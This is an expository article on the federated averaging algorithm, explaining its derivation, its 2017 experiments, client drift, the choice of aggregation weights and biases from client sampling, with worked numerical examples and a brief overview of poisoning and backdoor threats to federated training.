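# Federated averaging (FedAvg), its aggregation weights, and its use as the baseline for robust federated learning

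## Training one model on data held by many clients

Federated averaging (FedAvg) is an algorithm for training one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Each owner trains a copy of the model on its own data, and a coordinating computer averages the copies. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2017) proposed the algorithm and named the general approach federated learning. The researchers worked at Google and had phones in mind, because phones hold photographs and typed messages that would make excellent training data but that their owners have good reasons not to share. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024), a review that covers production systems at Google, Apple and Meta, still counted FedAvg and its variants among the most popular algorithms in practice.

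### Models, losses and gradients

A model can be treated here as a long list of numbers, called its parameters, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Training changes the parameters until the outputs are good. Even the small network that McMahan and colleagues trained to recognise handwritten digits has 1,663,370 parameters. The list is a vector $w$. Two models of the same design have vectors of the same length, so a computer can average them entry by entry, as federated averaging does.

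A loss function measures how badly the model does on an example. For a keyboard that predicts the next word, an example is a stretch of text together with the word that really came next, and the loss is large if the model gave that word a low probability. With $f_i(w)$ for the loss on example $i$, training on $n$ examples is a search for the $w$ that makes the average loss small:

$$f(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(w)$$

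The gradient $\nabla f(w)$ is a vector of slopes, one per parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter grows, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss. For example, if a model has one parameter and its loss is $(w-3)^2$, the loss and the slope are both 4 at $w=5$. A step of 0.1 times the slope moves $w$ down to 4.6, and the loss falls to 2.56. The factor 0.1 is the learning rate, usually written $\eta$.

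Computing the gradient of the loss over all the data before every step is slow, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes it on a small random batch of examples, steps against it, and repeats with another batch. Each batch's gradient differs somewhat from the full gradient, but it is right on average, so the errors largely cancel over many steps. This works because the batches are random samples of the whole dataset, and the text on one person's phone is not a random sample of what everybody types.

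### One round on a phone keyboard

Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android phones, uses a model to suggest the next word as someone types. The best training data for this model is what people type on their phones, because the language of chat differs a good deal from the language of Wikipedia. This text also needs no human labelling, since the next word typed serves as the label. But McMahan and colleagues point out that it includes passwords and private messages.

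In federated training each phone is a client and Google's coordinating computer is the server. Training proceeds in rounds. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a long survey of the field, divide a round into five steps:

1. The server selects some clients from those that are eligible at the moment.
2. The selected clients download the current shared model.
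3. Each of them trains its copy on its own data, for instance with SGD.
4. The server collects the results and combines them.
5. The server changes the shared model accordingly, and the next round begins.

According to Google's help page *Learn how Gboard gets better*, a phone takes part only while it is charging, on Wi-Fi and not in use. The typed text stays on the phone.

Each client sends the server its update, the difference between its locally trained model and the shared model it started from. If the shared model is $w$ and client $k$ ends up with $w_k$, its update is $\Delta_k = w_k - w$, a vector with one entry per model parameter. If someone often types "grief" after "good", their phone's update shifts the parameters towards predicting that pair of words. The server then applies an aggregation rule, a function that combines all the clients' updates into one update of the shared model.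 In FedAvg, this rule is a weighted average.

Google has since rebuilt this system. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Gboard training in which phones encrypt their training examples and upload them. Training runs in trusted execution environments, which are isolated server hardware whose contents even the operator cannot read. This hardware decrypts the examples only for programs that Google has published in advance. Phones in the new system send no updates, but the research on aggregation rules assumes the older arrangement, in which clients do the training.

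### What sets this apart from a data centre

Engineers were splitting training across many machines long before 2017, but they did so inside data centres, where they could shuffle the data and divide it evenly among the machines. McMahan and colleagues listed four properties that distinguish the federated case.

The data are non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). The examples don't all come at random from one common source, because each phone's data reflect one person's habits. The average loss on client $k$'s own examples is $F_k(w)$. If the examples were assigned to phones at random, each $F_k$ would equal the overall loss $f$ on average. On real phones, $F_k$ can be an arbitrarily bad approximation to $f$, so a client that lowers its own loss may move the shared model toward parameters that suit few other people.

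The data are also unbalanced, since some people type far more than others. This raises the question of how much weight each client should get.

Training involves a very large number of clients. McMahan and colleagues expected them to far outnumber the examples on a typical client.

Finally, communication is limited. Phones are often offline or on slow or expensive connections, and McMahan and colleagues assumed an upload speed of 1 MB per second or less. Computation is hardly a constraint by comparison, because each phone's dataset is small and its processor is fairly fast. FedAvg therefore has each client do more computation per round so that training needs fewer rounds.

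Of these properties, non-IID data make it hardest to protect the server against bad updates, because even honest clients, such as a phone in Texas and a phone in Yorkshire, return different updates. Their owners also sleep and charge their phones at different hours, so the mix of clients in a round changes over the day.

### Phones and organisations

Federated learning covers two rather different situations. Cross-device training runs on phones or other consumer devices. Cross-silo training involves organisations that cannot pool their records, such as hospitals training on medical data or banks building a fraud detector.

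Avent and colleagues give orders of magnitude for the cross-device case: a population of a million to ten billion devices, 50 to 5,000 devices selected by the server for each round, and 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. They expect at least 5% of the selected devices to drop out before finishing. Daly, Xiao and colleagues report on a Japanese language model that Gboard's older system trained for 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 phones in each round. Of the 35.5 million phones available at some point, only 8.5 million contributed. Another 20.5 million never received any work from the server, and the remaining 6.5 million received some but never completed it. The rounds had 19.5 million places in all, so each contributing phone took part a little more than twice on average.

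Cross-silo training involves few clients, typically 2 to 100 according to Avent and colleagues, though *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) allows for hundreds. The server can identify each organisation, the organisations are almost always online, and all or most of them normally take part in every round.

An attacker who controls one phone among millions may get to send only one or two updates during training. An attacker who controls one hospital out of ten supplies a tenth of the updates in every round and can adjust the attack between rounds. Hospitals and banks are harder to take over, however. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue in *Back to the Drawing Board*, a study of attacks on production systems, that outright tampering with such clients is unlikely because contracts bind them and professionals maintain their software.

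### Faulty clients and hostile ones

An honest client runs the training procedure as prescribed on its real data, which may be unusual. For example, the phone of a teenager who writes in slang found in no dictionary is still an honest client.

A Byzantine client may send anything, through fault or malice. The term comes from distributed computing, where a Byzantine fault can produce arbitrary output. For example, a phone that returns random numbers because of a damaged memory chip is a Byzantine client, even without an attacker. Theorists like the concept because it covers the worst case, so a rule that tolerates arbitrary vectors from a few clients also tolerates any attack by those clients.

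A compromised client is one that an attacker owns or controls, such as a phone on which malware has replaced the keyboard app. One attacker may control many clients and coordinate what they send. The attacker can also inspect the model under attack, because the server sends the current shared model to every client it selects.

Attacks differ in what the attacker can change. In data poisoning, the client corrupts its training data but runs the training procedure as prescribed. For example, a user could type "vote for Smith" into a phone ten thousand times and let the keyboard learn from it as usual. In model poisoning, the client alters the update directly. A user could do this by modifying the app to return a vector of their choosing, regardless of the text on the phone.

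Model poisoning is at least as powerful as data poisoning, because poisoned data always produce some update, and a client that can send any update can send that one. Avent and colleagues conjectured that it is strictly more powerful, though they knew of no formal proof. Far more clients may be able to poison data, however, because typing nonsense takes no technical skill, while forging an update means breaking into the software. In Gboard's newer design, an attacker who controls a phone can still upload false text but has no opportunity to write an update by hand.

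Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack is meant to lower the model's overall accuracy; on a keyboard, the suggestions would become useless for everyone. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen, while accuracy on other inputs stays normal. For example, the keyboard might work normally except that it always suggests the same bank after the words "the best bank is".

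Much of the research on backdoors uses images, and Avent and colleagues describe two versions of one example. In the first, the attacker adds a small visual mark to training pictures of green cars and labels them "bird". The trained model then classifies green cars as birds whenever the mark is present. In the second, the model classifies all green cars as birds without any mark, so the attacker doesn't need to alter the picture that triggers the error. In both versions, an engineer measuring overall accuracy will probably not notice the backdoor, because green cars make up a tiny share of any test set.

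### What the server can see

Federated learning can reveal what a user typed even though the text stays on the phone. Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, attacked Gboard's next-word model and recovered typed words with high accuracy. They could often recover the word order too, and so whole sentences. Adding noise on the phone did not stop the attack.

Secure aggregation, the standard answer to this, is a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. In the usual design, each pair of clients agrees on two random vectors that add up to zero, and each client adds one of them to its update before sending it. Each masked update looks like noise on its own, but the masks cancel in the sum. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) gives the example of text messages: the server could learn that one or more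 people in the group had written a certain word, but not who. Google has used the technique in training Gboard's language models. A weighted average needs only sums, so secure aggregation suits FedAvg well, but it does not suit rules that compare the updates with one another.

In a data centre, an engineer who suspects bad training examples can open the dataset and delete them. A federated server receives only vectors from the clients, each perhaps millions of entries long, or under secure aggregation only their total. An odd vector may come from a broken phone, an attacker, or someone who writes in a dialect that few other users share. The server has to decide what to do with the vectors it receives without seeing the text that would show which of these is the cause.

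## The federated averaging algorithm

In FedAvg, the server averages the vectors that clients return, giving more weight to clients with more examples. McMahan and colleagues arrived at this rule by starting from ordinary gradient descent and moving some of the work from the server to the clients.

### From averaging gradients to averaging models

Let there be $K$ clients, and let client $k$ hold $n_k$ of the $n$ examples. With $F_k(w)$ for the average loss on that client's own examples, as before, the loss over everyone's data is

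$$f(w) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n} F_k(w)$$

This is the overall loss from the previous section, with the examples grouped by client. A phone that holds 50 of 100 messages has weight $p_k = n_k/n = 1/2$. Because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, the gradient of $f$ is the average of the clients' gradients with the same weights $p_k$.

The server can therefore take a gradient step on data it never sees. Each client computes its gradient over all its examples at the current shared model $w_t$ and sends it in, and the server steps against the average:

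$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_{k} p_k \nabla F_k(w_t)$$

This procedure is called FedSGD. It is exactly gradient descent on the pooled data if every client takes part, and SGD with a very large batch if a random selection does.

The clients could just as well take the step themselves. Client $k$ then computes $w_k = w_t - \eta \nabla F_k(w_t)$ and sends back this new model, and the server averages the models:

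$$\sum_k p_k w_k = \sum_k p_k w_t - \eta \sum_k p_k \nabla F_k(w_t) = w_t - \eta \sum_k p_k \nabla F_k(w_t)$$

The last step holds because the weights add up to 1. After one local step, averaging models therefore gives the same result as averaging gradients. The Vector Institute's online tutorial *FedAvg* points out that this rearrangement saves no communication by itself, because a model has as many entries as its gradient. But a client with its own copy of the model can take more than one local step before sending anything, and FedAvg lets it take many.

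FedAvg stops matching gradient descent exactly at the second local step. Each client computes its second gradient at its own updated model, and these models differ, so the server no longer averages gradients computed at the same point.

### The algorithm

In the following pseudocode, $K$ is the number of clients, $n_k$ the number of examples on client $k$, and η the learning rate.

```
Server:
    w ← initial model
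    for each round:
        m ← max(C · K, 1)
        S ← random set of m clients
        for each client k in S, in parallel:
            w_k ← ClientUpdate(k, w)
        N ← sum of n_k over the clients in S
        w ← sum of (n_k / N) · w_k over the clients in S

ClientUpdate(k, w):
    split client k's examples into batches of size B
    repeat E times:
        for each batch b:
            w ← w − η · (gradient of the average loss on b, at w)
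    return w
```

The averaging line divides by the number of examples on the selected clients, so the weights in each round add up to 1. The line as first published summed over all clients, which McMahan and colleagues later corrected. Because the weights add up to 1, the server would get the same new model by averaging the updates $\Delta_k$ and adding the result to $w$.

Three settings control how much computation each round takes. The client fraction $C$ is the share of clients that the server selects, so with 100 clients and $C = 0.1$, ten train in each round. McMahan and colleagues use $C = 0$ to mean one client per round. The number of local epochs $E$ is how many times each selected client goes through its data in a round. The batch size $B$ is how many examples go into each gradient, and $B = \infty$ means that the client treats all its data as one batch. A client with 600 examples,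 $E = 5$ and $B = 10$ goes through 60 batches five times, for a total of 300 local steps. With $E = 1$ and $B = \infty$ it takes one step, and the algorithm is FedSGD.

### One round by hand

Suppose a model has one parameter, $w$, which predicts the number of words in the next message. Ann's phone holds 50 messages of 2 words each, Ben's holds 30 of 4 words, and Cara's holds 20 of 8 words. The loss on a message is the squared error, so Ann's loss is $(w-2)^2$, Ben's is $(w-4)^2$ and Cara's is $(w-8)^2$. The overall loss is lowest when $w$ is the average length of the 100 messages, 3.8 words.

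Training starts at $w = 0$ with a learning rate of 0.1. The slope of Ann's loss there is $2(0-2) = -4$, so one step moves her copy of $w$ to 0.4. Each further step covers a fifth of the remaining distance to 2.

| Client | Weight | Own best value | Copy after 1 local step | Copy after 5 local steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.5 | 2 | 0.40 | 1.34 |
| Ben | 0.3 | 4 | 0.80 | 2.69 |
| Cara | 0.2 | 8 | 1.60 | 5.38 |
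| Weighted average | | 3.8 | 0.76 | 2.55 |

With one local step, the shared model moves from 0 to 0.76. Averaging the gradients gives the same result, since the slopes are −4, −8 and −16, their weighted average is −7.6, and a tenth of that is a step of 0.76. With five local steps, the shared model reaches 2.55 after one round. FedSGD needs five rounds to reach the same point, which takes five times the communication. A second round of FedAvg brings the model to 3.39.

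### Why averaging parameters can work

In this example, the average lies sensibly between the three copies. But a neural network's loss is not convex, so averaging the parameters of two good networks may not produce a good one.

Engineers had tried averaging before 2017 to split training across machines. In *Distributed Training Strategies for the Structured Perceptron*, McDonald, Hall and Mann (2010) studied a simple linear classifier. They showed that the obvious method, training a separate model to completion on each machine's share of the data and averaging once at the end, can fail. They constructed a dataset of four examples, two per machine. Each machine finds parameters that classify its own two examples correctly, and some parameters classify all four correctly, but every weighted average of the two machines' models misclassifies at least one.

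McDonald and colleagues addressed this by averaging repeatedly. Each machine makes one pass over its data, the system averages the models and sends the result back to every machine, and the next pass starts from there. They proved that this procedure finds parameters that classify every training example correctly whenever such parameters exist. It scored 87.9 on the standard accuracy measure in a test on recognising names in news text, with the data split ten ways, against 85.8 for the same classifier trained on one machine with all the data.

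Povey, Zhang and Khudanpur (2014), in *Parallel training of DNNs with Natural Gradient and Parameter Averaging*, did the same with neural networks for speech recognition, averaging every minute or two. This worked poorly with ordinary SGD but well with a modified version that rescales the gradient. Training sped up in proportion to the number of processors, up to about four or eight. They averaged the machines' changes rather than adding them to keep training stable. If four machines have each nearly reached the best value of a parameter, adding their changes overshoots that value by about three times the starting distance.

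Both teams split one dataset among their machines, so the machines had similar data. McMahan and colleagues adopted the repeated averaging and applied it to clients whose data differ.

They also tested how much the starting point matters. They trained two networks for 240 SGD steps each on separate random sets of 600 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and then averaged their parameters in varying proportions. The average was much worse than either network when the two had started from different random parameters. When they had started from the same ones, an equal average had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either network alone.

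Part of the reason is that the internal units of a network have no fixed order. One network's first unit might respond to loops and its second to vertical strokes, while another network has the same two detectors in the opposite order. Both networks work, but if they are averaged, each unit responds half to loops and half to strokes. Networks that start from the same model and train for a limited time tend to keep their units in corresponding places. In FedAvg, all clients start every round from the same shared model, so their units tend to stay aligned.

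### The experiments of 2017

McMahan and colleagues mostly measured how many rounds of communication each algorithm needed to reach a target test accuracy. They tuned the learning rate separately for each setting, typically over 11 to 13 values, so FedSGD's worse results were not due to a poorly chosen learning rate.

The main MNIST experiment divided the training images among 100 clients, 600 each, in two ways. The IID version shuffled the images first. The non-IID version sorted them by digit, cut them into 200 blocks of 300 and gave each client two blocks, so most clients had only two different digits. Ten clients took part in each round, and the target was 99% accuracy with the network of 1.66 million parameters.

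| Algorithm | $E$ | $B$ | Local steps per round | Rounds, IID | Rounds, two-digit clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedSGD | 1 | ∞ | 1 | 626 | 483 |
| FedAvg | 5 | ∞ | 5 | 179 | 1,000 |
| FedAvg | 1 | 50 | 12 | 65 | 600 |
| FedAvg | 20 | ∞ | 20 | 234 | 672 |
| FedAvg | 1 | 10 | 60 | 34 | 350 |
| FedAvg | 5 | 50 | 60 | 29 | 334 |
| FedAvg | 20 | 50 | 240 | 32 | 426 |
| FedAvg | 5 | 10 | 300 | 20 | 229 |
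| FedAvg | 20 | 10 | 1,200 | 18 | 173 |

On shuffled data, FedAvg needed fewer rounds than FedSGD at every setting, and the best setting reduced the number from 626 to 18. When each client held only two digits, the best setting reduced it from 483 to 173, but FedAvg was slower than FedSGD at three of the eight settings. At one of those three, with five full-batch steps, it took more than twice as many rounds.

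FedAvg also needed less computation than FedSGD on shuffled data, but more on two-digit clients. On shuffled data, 18 rounds of 20 epochs come to 360 passes over a client's data for each client slot in a round, compared with 626 for FedSGD. On two-digit clients, 173 rounds of 20 epochs come to 3,460 passes, compared with 483 for FedSGD. There FedAvg reduced communication 2.8-fold but used about seven times as much computation. This may still be worthwhile for phones that train while charging overnight.

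Using more clients per round also reduced the number of rounds needed, with diminishing returns. In a test with a smaller network, two-digit clients, $E = 1$ and $B = 10$, training needed 3,275 rounds with one client per round, 664 with ten and 380 with all hundred.

The second dataset, the complete works of Shakespeare, was closer to real use. McMahan and colleagues treated each speaking role with at least two lines as a client, which gave 1,146 clients, and trained a model to predict the next character. FedSGD needed 3,906 rounds to reach 54% accuracy, while FedAvg with $E = 5$ and $B = 10$ needed 41. When they shuffled the same lines evenly among the clients, FedSGD needed 2,488 rounds and FedAvg needed 192. FedAvg's advantage was therefore larger on the data split by role, which were non-IID and unbalanced. The researchers conjectured that a few roles with many lines made long local training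 especially valuable.

"Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data" tested FedAvg on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, only with the images shuffled and divided equally among 100 clients. Ordinary SGD on the pooled data reached 85% accuracy after 99,000 steps, each of which would require a communication round in a federated system. FedAvg reached the same accuracy in 2,000 rounds, and FedSGD never reached it.

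The largest test trained a next-word model with nearly 5 million parameters. Its data were 10 million public posts from a social network, grouped by author into more than 500,000 clients. With 200 clients per round, FedSGD took 820 rounds to predict 10.5% of next words correctly, and FedAvg took 35. In this test, one local epoch worked slightly better than five.

More local training can also do harm. On the Shakespeare data with a fixed learning rate, training with very large $E$ stalled at a poor loss or diverged. This did not happen with the MNIST network. McMahan and colleagues suggested reducing local training towards the end, much as engineers already reduce the learning rate.

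The FedAvg paper's abstract describes the method as "robust to the unbalanced and non-IID data distributions" of federated learning. Averaging gave some benefit even when the clients' models were trained on entirely different pairs of digits, which the paper treats as strong evidence of robustness. Robustness here means tolerance of unusual data from honest clients. The paper explicitly excludes from its scope clients that send corrupted updates, clients that never respond, and data that change during training. Every client in these experiments ran the prescribed procedure on real examples, so the results don't show what malicious clients could do.

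### Client drift

The slow settings on two-digit clients have a common explanation. Over several local steps, each client's copy of the model moves towards the parameters that suit its own data, which may be far from those that suit all clients together. Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019) named this client drift in *SCAFFOLD*.

Drift does no damage in the example with the three phones. At the best shared value of 3.8, Ann's copy moves down towards 2, Ben's moves up slightly and Cara's moves up a lot, but the weighted moves cancel exactly because the three loss curves are equally steep. In a real network, a parameter may matter far more for one client's examples than for another's, so the moves may not cancel.

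So let Cara's loss be $4(w-8)^2$, four times as steep as before. The best shared value is now 5.375, since errors on her messages add more to the overall loss. FedSGD with a learning rate of 0.1 settles at this value. With five local steps, a round that starts at 5.375 takes Ann's copy to 3.11, Ben's to 4.45 and Cara's to 8.00. Their weighted average is 4.49, so the round moves the shared model away from the best value. Further rounds settle at 4.17, where the overall loss is 14.1 instead of 11.8. Cara's copy gets almost all the way to 8 in its first two steps and barely moves after that, while Ann's keeps moving towards 2. The extra steps thus cancel out the greater influence that Cara's steeper loss should have on the shared model. With an unlimited number of local steps, the shared model would end up at 3.8, the weighted average of the values that minimize each client's own loss.

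A smaller learning rate reduces the error. At 0.01, the same five-step procedure settles at 5.22. Li, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence of FedAvg on Non-IID Data*, proved that some such error is unavoidable in general by constructing a problem on which FedAvg with full batches and any fixed learning rate stops short of the optimum. The remaining distance grows with the learning rate and with the number of local steps beyond the first. If the learning rate shrinks during training, FedAvg reaches the optimum on bowl-shaped losses, and its error falls in proportion to $1/T$ after $T$ local steps.

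Their analysis also accounts for the trade-off in choosing how long clients should train. If $H$ is the number of local steps per round, their bound on the number of rounds needed has roughly the form

$$aH + \frac{b}{H} + c$$

where the constants depend on the problem. The second term is the saving from doing more work per round, and the first is the cost of drift, so the number of rounds first falls and then rises as $H$ grows. Li and colleagues saw this pattern in experiments on several unbalanced datasets, though not on a balanced version of MNIST.

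Drift can slow FedAvg even when every client uses full batches and takes part in every round. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that, under these conditions, FedAvg with two or more local steps converges more slowly than ordinary gradient descent on some problems. The gap grows with how much the clients' gradients differ. In their own algorithm, SCAFFOLD, each client stores an estimate of its gradient, and the server keeps the average of these estimates over all clients. At every local step, the client corrects its update by subtracting its own estimate from its current gradient and adding the average. Clients must keep their estimates between rounds, so SCAFFOLD suits hospitals that take part repeatedly better than phones that may take part only twice.

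The accuracy lost to drift depends heavily on the data. *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (2018) measured this loss under extreme conditions. When each client held images of only one class, FedAvg lost up to 51% in accuracy compared with SGD on CIFAR-10 and up to 11% on MNIST. With two classes per client, the losses were about 15% and 2%. A CIFAR-10 network that had first been trained normally got worse when FedAvg continued its training on such clients.

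Hardly any real client has data that extreme. Wang, Das and colleagues (2022), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Data*, argue that the theory is too pessimistic because it measures how much the clients' gradients differ from one another, and large differences may cancel in the average, as they do in the first version of the phone example. They instead measure how far the average model moves when all clients start at the best shared model and train locally. On many realistic federated datasets, it hardly moved. This fits earlier findings that SCAFFOLD, which should easily beat FedAvg according to the theory, performs about the same on such data. It also fits the 2017 results, in which FedAvg had trouble with artificially sorted digits but not with Shakespeare's characters. Wang and colleagues accept that drift is a serious problem on artificially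 split data. Where drift is large, they suggest that training a separate model for each client may serve people better than finding a better way to train one model for all.

When the clients are phones, random client selection may be a bigger problem than client drift. *FedVARP* (2022) splits FedAvg's remaining error into three parts: noise from small batches, client drift, and the random selection of clients in each round. The drift part disappears when clients take only one local step. When only some of the clients take part, the drift part shrinks faster during training than the selection part, so convergence is slowed mostly by using a different small group of clients in each round.

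### FedAvg in 2025 and 2026

Gboard remained the best-known application of FedAvg. Xu and Zhang (2025) report in *Synthetic and federated* that all of Gboard's production language models trained on user data used federated learning with differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one person. This method keeps FedAvg's local training and averaging, but caps the length of each update and adds random noise. Daly and colleagues describe a newer system in which the training moves to Google's servers.

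Researchers still apply plain FedAvg to new problems, sometimes with poor results. Villegas-Ch (2026), in *Structural impact of non-IID heterogeneity on federated behavioral anomaly detection*, used it to detect abnormal behaviour in industrial sensors and connected medical devices. A model trained on the pooled data detected 99.3% of the anomalies, while the federated model detected 53.0% overall and only 29.0% on the medical devices. The federated model still ranked abnormal behaviour above normal behaviour almost perfectly, but its scores had shifted, so about half of the anomalies fell below the alarm threshold. Resetting the threshold might recover many of them.

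Sending billions of parameters back and forth every round is impractical, so most federated fine-tuning of large language models uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original model and trains a small addition to it. For a matrix $W$ of the model, clients learn two thin matrices $B$ and $A$ and use $W + BA$ in its place. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, a client sends about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. NVIDIA (2026) reports that training only such additions to a model that handles both text and images cut each client's traffic from 28.6 GB to 0.094 GB per round, while the model kept about 97% of the performance of centralised training. *FedLoVA* (Khazaei, Buyukates and Hatzinakos, 2026) reduces traffic by up to another 7.8 times compared with existing methods. Its clients train additions to two kinds of matrix in each layer but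 share only the kind that settles faster.

*Beyond Parameter Aggregation* (2026) describes the direct way to combine LoRA with FedAvg, in which the server averages the $A$ matrices and the $B$ matrices separately. This is not the same as averaging what the clients have learned, because the model uses the product of the two matrices. Suppose each matrix is a single number, and one client has $B = 1$ and $A = 3$ while another has $B = 3$ and $A = 1$. Both have learned an addition of 3, but the averages are 2 and 2, whose product is 4. Yan, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *FedMomentum*, trace noise in federated fine-tuning to this mismatch. They rebuild a pair of thin matrices that captures the main part of the combined change, and later merge the remainder into the frozen model.

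FedAvg is also used in data centres, where the data doesn't need to be kept separate. DiLoCo trains language models from scratch on groups of processors with slow links between them. Each group takes many local steps, and DiLoCo then averages the groups' changes to the model. As *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains, the system treats this average as a gradient and passes it to a second optimiser, usually SGD with momentum, which carries over part of the updates from previous rounds.

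## What the aggregation weights mean

The aggregation weights determine whose data the shared model fits best. FedAvg's default weight for client $k$ is $p_k = n_k/n$, the client's share of all the examples. Other weights lead to different models. A client's actual influence may also differ from its assigned weight, because random client selection and unequal numbers of local steps both change that influence.

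### Counting examples or counting clients

The loss $F_k$ is an average over client $k$'s $n_k$ examples, so each example has a weight of $1/n_k$ in it. Multiplying $F_k$ by $n_k/n$ gives each example a weight of $1/n$, whichever client holds it. This is the same weight the example would have if the server had pooled the data.

The main alternative is to give every client the same weight, $1/K$. Each example on client $k$ then has a weight of $1/(K n_k)$, so an example counts for more if its client has fewer examples. *A General Theory for Client Sampling in Federated Learning* (Fraboni, Vidal and colleagues, 2021) describes equal weights and FedAvg's weights as the two choices people make in practice.

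In the earlier example, Ann, Ben and Cara have 50, 30 and 20 messages of 2, 4 and 8 words, and the best shared prediction under example weighting is 3.8 words. With equal weighting, each of Cara's messages counts 2.5 times as much as each of Ann's, and the best prediction rises to 4.67 words.

Example weighting favours clients with a lot of data. In a keyboard app, these are the people who type most. They also see the most suggestions, so example weighting makes sense if the goal is to minimise errors per word typed. Equal weighting makes more sense if the goal is a model that works for as many people as possible, including those who type little.

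*Federated Learning for Epileptic Seizure Prediction Across Heterogeneous EEG Datasets* (2025) warns that weighting hospitals by dataset size may under-represent small hospitals and bias the model towards large ones. This matters particularly if other hospitals will use the model later, since their patients may resemble a small hospital's as easily as a large one's.

Example weighting also has a statistical justification. If all clients' data come from the same source, a client with 400 examples gives a more reliable estimate than one with 100, so it should get more weight. This argument is weaker for non-IID data because a client with more data may not have a better model, as *FedVG* (2026) points out. FedVG instead sets the weights using gradients computed on a shared validation dataset, which requires suitable data outside the clients.

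Capping the size of each client's dataset is a compromise. McMahan and colleagues limited each author to 5,000 words in their experiment with social network posts, so nobody could get a very large weight by posting a lot.

### Weights that depend on the loss

Neither weighting guarantees that the model works tolerably for everyone. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019) proposed agnostic federated learning, which prepares for the worst mixture of clients on which the model might be used:

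$$\min_w \max_{\lambda} \sum_k \lambda_k F_k(w)$$

The $\lambda_k$ are non-negative weights that add up to 1. If any such weights are allowed, the maximum puts all the weight on the client with the highest loss, so training minimizes the highest client loss.

Li, Sanjabi, Beirami and Smith (2019) proposed a milder version, which their algorithm q-FedAvg minimizes:

$$\sum_k \frac{p_k}{q+1} F_k(w)^{q+1}$$

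The gradient of this expression multiplies each client's usual weight by $F_k(w)^q$, so clients with a high loss count for more. With $q = 0$ this is the ordinary FedAvg objective, and as $q$ grows it approaches the worst-client objective. The three phones show the differences:

| Objective | Best shared value | Ann's loss | Ben's loss | Cara's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example weighting | 3.80 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 17.6 |
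| q-FedAvg, $q = 1$ | 4.54 | 6.5 | 0.3 | 12.0 |
| Equal weighting | 4.67 | 7.1 | 0.4 | 11.1 |
| Worst client | 5.00 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 9.0 |

Shifting the weights towards clients with a high loss helps Cara and hurts Ann. But a client can also have a high loss because its data are corrupted, and both methods would then give those data more weight.

### The slip in the published pseudocode

The 2017 pseudocode selects $m$ of the $K$ clients for a round and then computes the new model as

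$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n} w_{t+1}^k$$

This is correct when every client takes part. Otherwise the sum includes models that don't exist, because clients the server did not select never trained one. In January 2023 McMahan and colleagues fixed the line in the fourth version of their preprint, *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks*. The corrected line sums only over the selected clients $S_t$ and divides by their total number of examples, as in the pseudocode given earlier.

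Suppose a programmer applies the old line to a 10% sample, so ten of 100 clients return models. If all the clients have equally many examples, each model gets a weight of 0.01, and the weights add up to 0.1 instead of 1. If all ten clients return 5 for some parameter, the new shared value is 0.5. Every other parameter also shrinks to about a tenth of its proper size, which ruins a neural network.

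The old line has a more charitable reading, in which clients that the server did not select count as returning the current shared model. Li and colleagues read it this way, as does *Clustered Sampling* (2021). The new model is then

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} p_k \Delta_k$$

The parameters keep their proper size, but the model moves only a tenth as far as it should. If the shared value is 4 and all ten clients return 5, the new value is 4.1 instead of 5. Li and colleagues tested this version and found that it learned more slowly than an alternative they analysed, even after tuning its learning rate. Their result is sometimes relevant to old code, but it does not apply to the corrected line.

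### How sampling changes the average

Even with the corrected line, sampling clients does not give the same result on average as full participation. Suppose three clients have 100, 100 and 800 examples, and their updates for one parameter are 0, 0 and 1. If all three take part, the weighted average is 0.8. If the server instead picks two clients at random in each round, a third of the time it picks the two small clients and gets 0. Otherwise it picks the large client and a small one, and gets 800/900, or about 0.89. The average over many rounds is about 0.59.

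The large client loses influence because its own examples raise the total by which the server divides, from 200 when it doesn't take part to 900 when it does. *FedShuffle* (Horvath, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example in which three clients hold 1, 2 and 3 examples and two clients take part in each round. The intended weights are 17%, 33% and 50%, but the average weights are 19%, 36% and 45%. The corrected line thus always pulls the weights somewhat towards equality. In a round with thousands of phones, the total hardly depends on any one phone, so the effect is tiny. It can be large when the server samples a few hospitals of very different sizes.

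A sampling scheme is unbiased if its expected result equals the result with full participation. Li and colleagues analysed two such schemes:

- In size-proportional sampling, the server draws $m$ clients with probabilities $p_k$ and averages their models equally. It may draw the same client twice, in which case that client's model counts twice.
- In uniform sampling with rescaling, the server draws $m$ different clients with equal probability and gives each the weight $p_k K/m$. The factor $K/m$ makes up for the rounds in which the client is absent.

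Both give the right answer on average, but individual rounds can be far off. Fraboni and colleagues derived the variance of a client's weight, which is $p_k(1-p_k)/m$ for size-proportional sampling and $(K/m-1)p_k^2$ for uniform sampling with rescaling. In the example with three clients, the average equals the large client's weight, so these formulas give its variance directly:

| Rule | Possible results | Mean | Variance |
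|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected FedAvg line | 0 or 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Size-proportional sampling | 0, 0.5 or 1 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Uniform sampling with rescaling | 0 or 1.2 | 0.80 | 0.32 |

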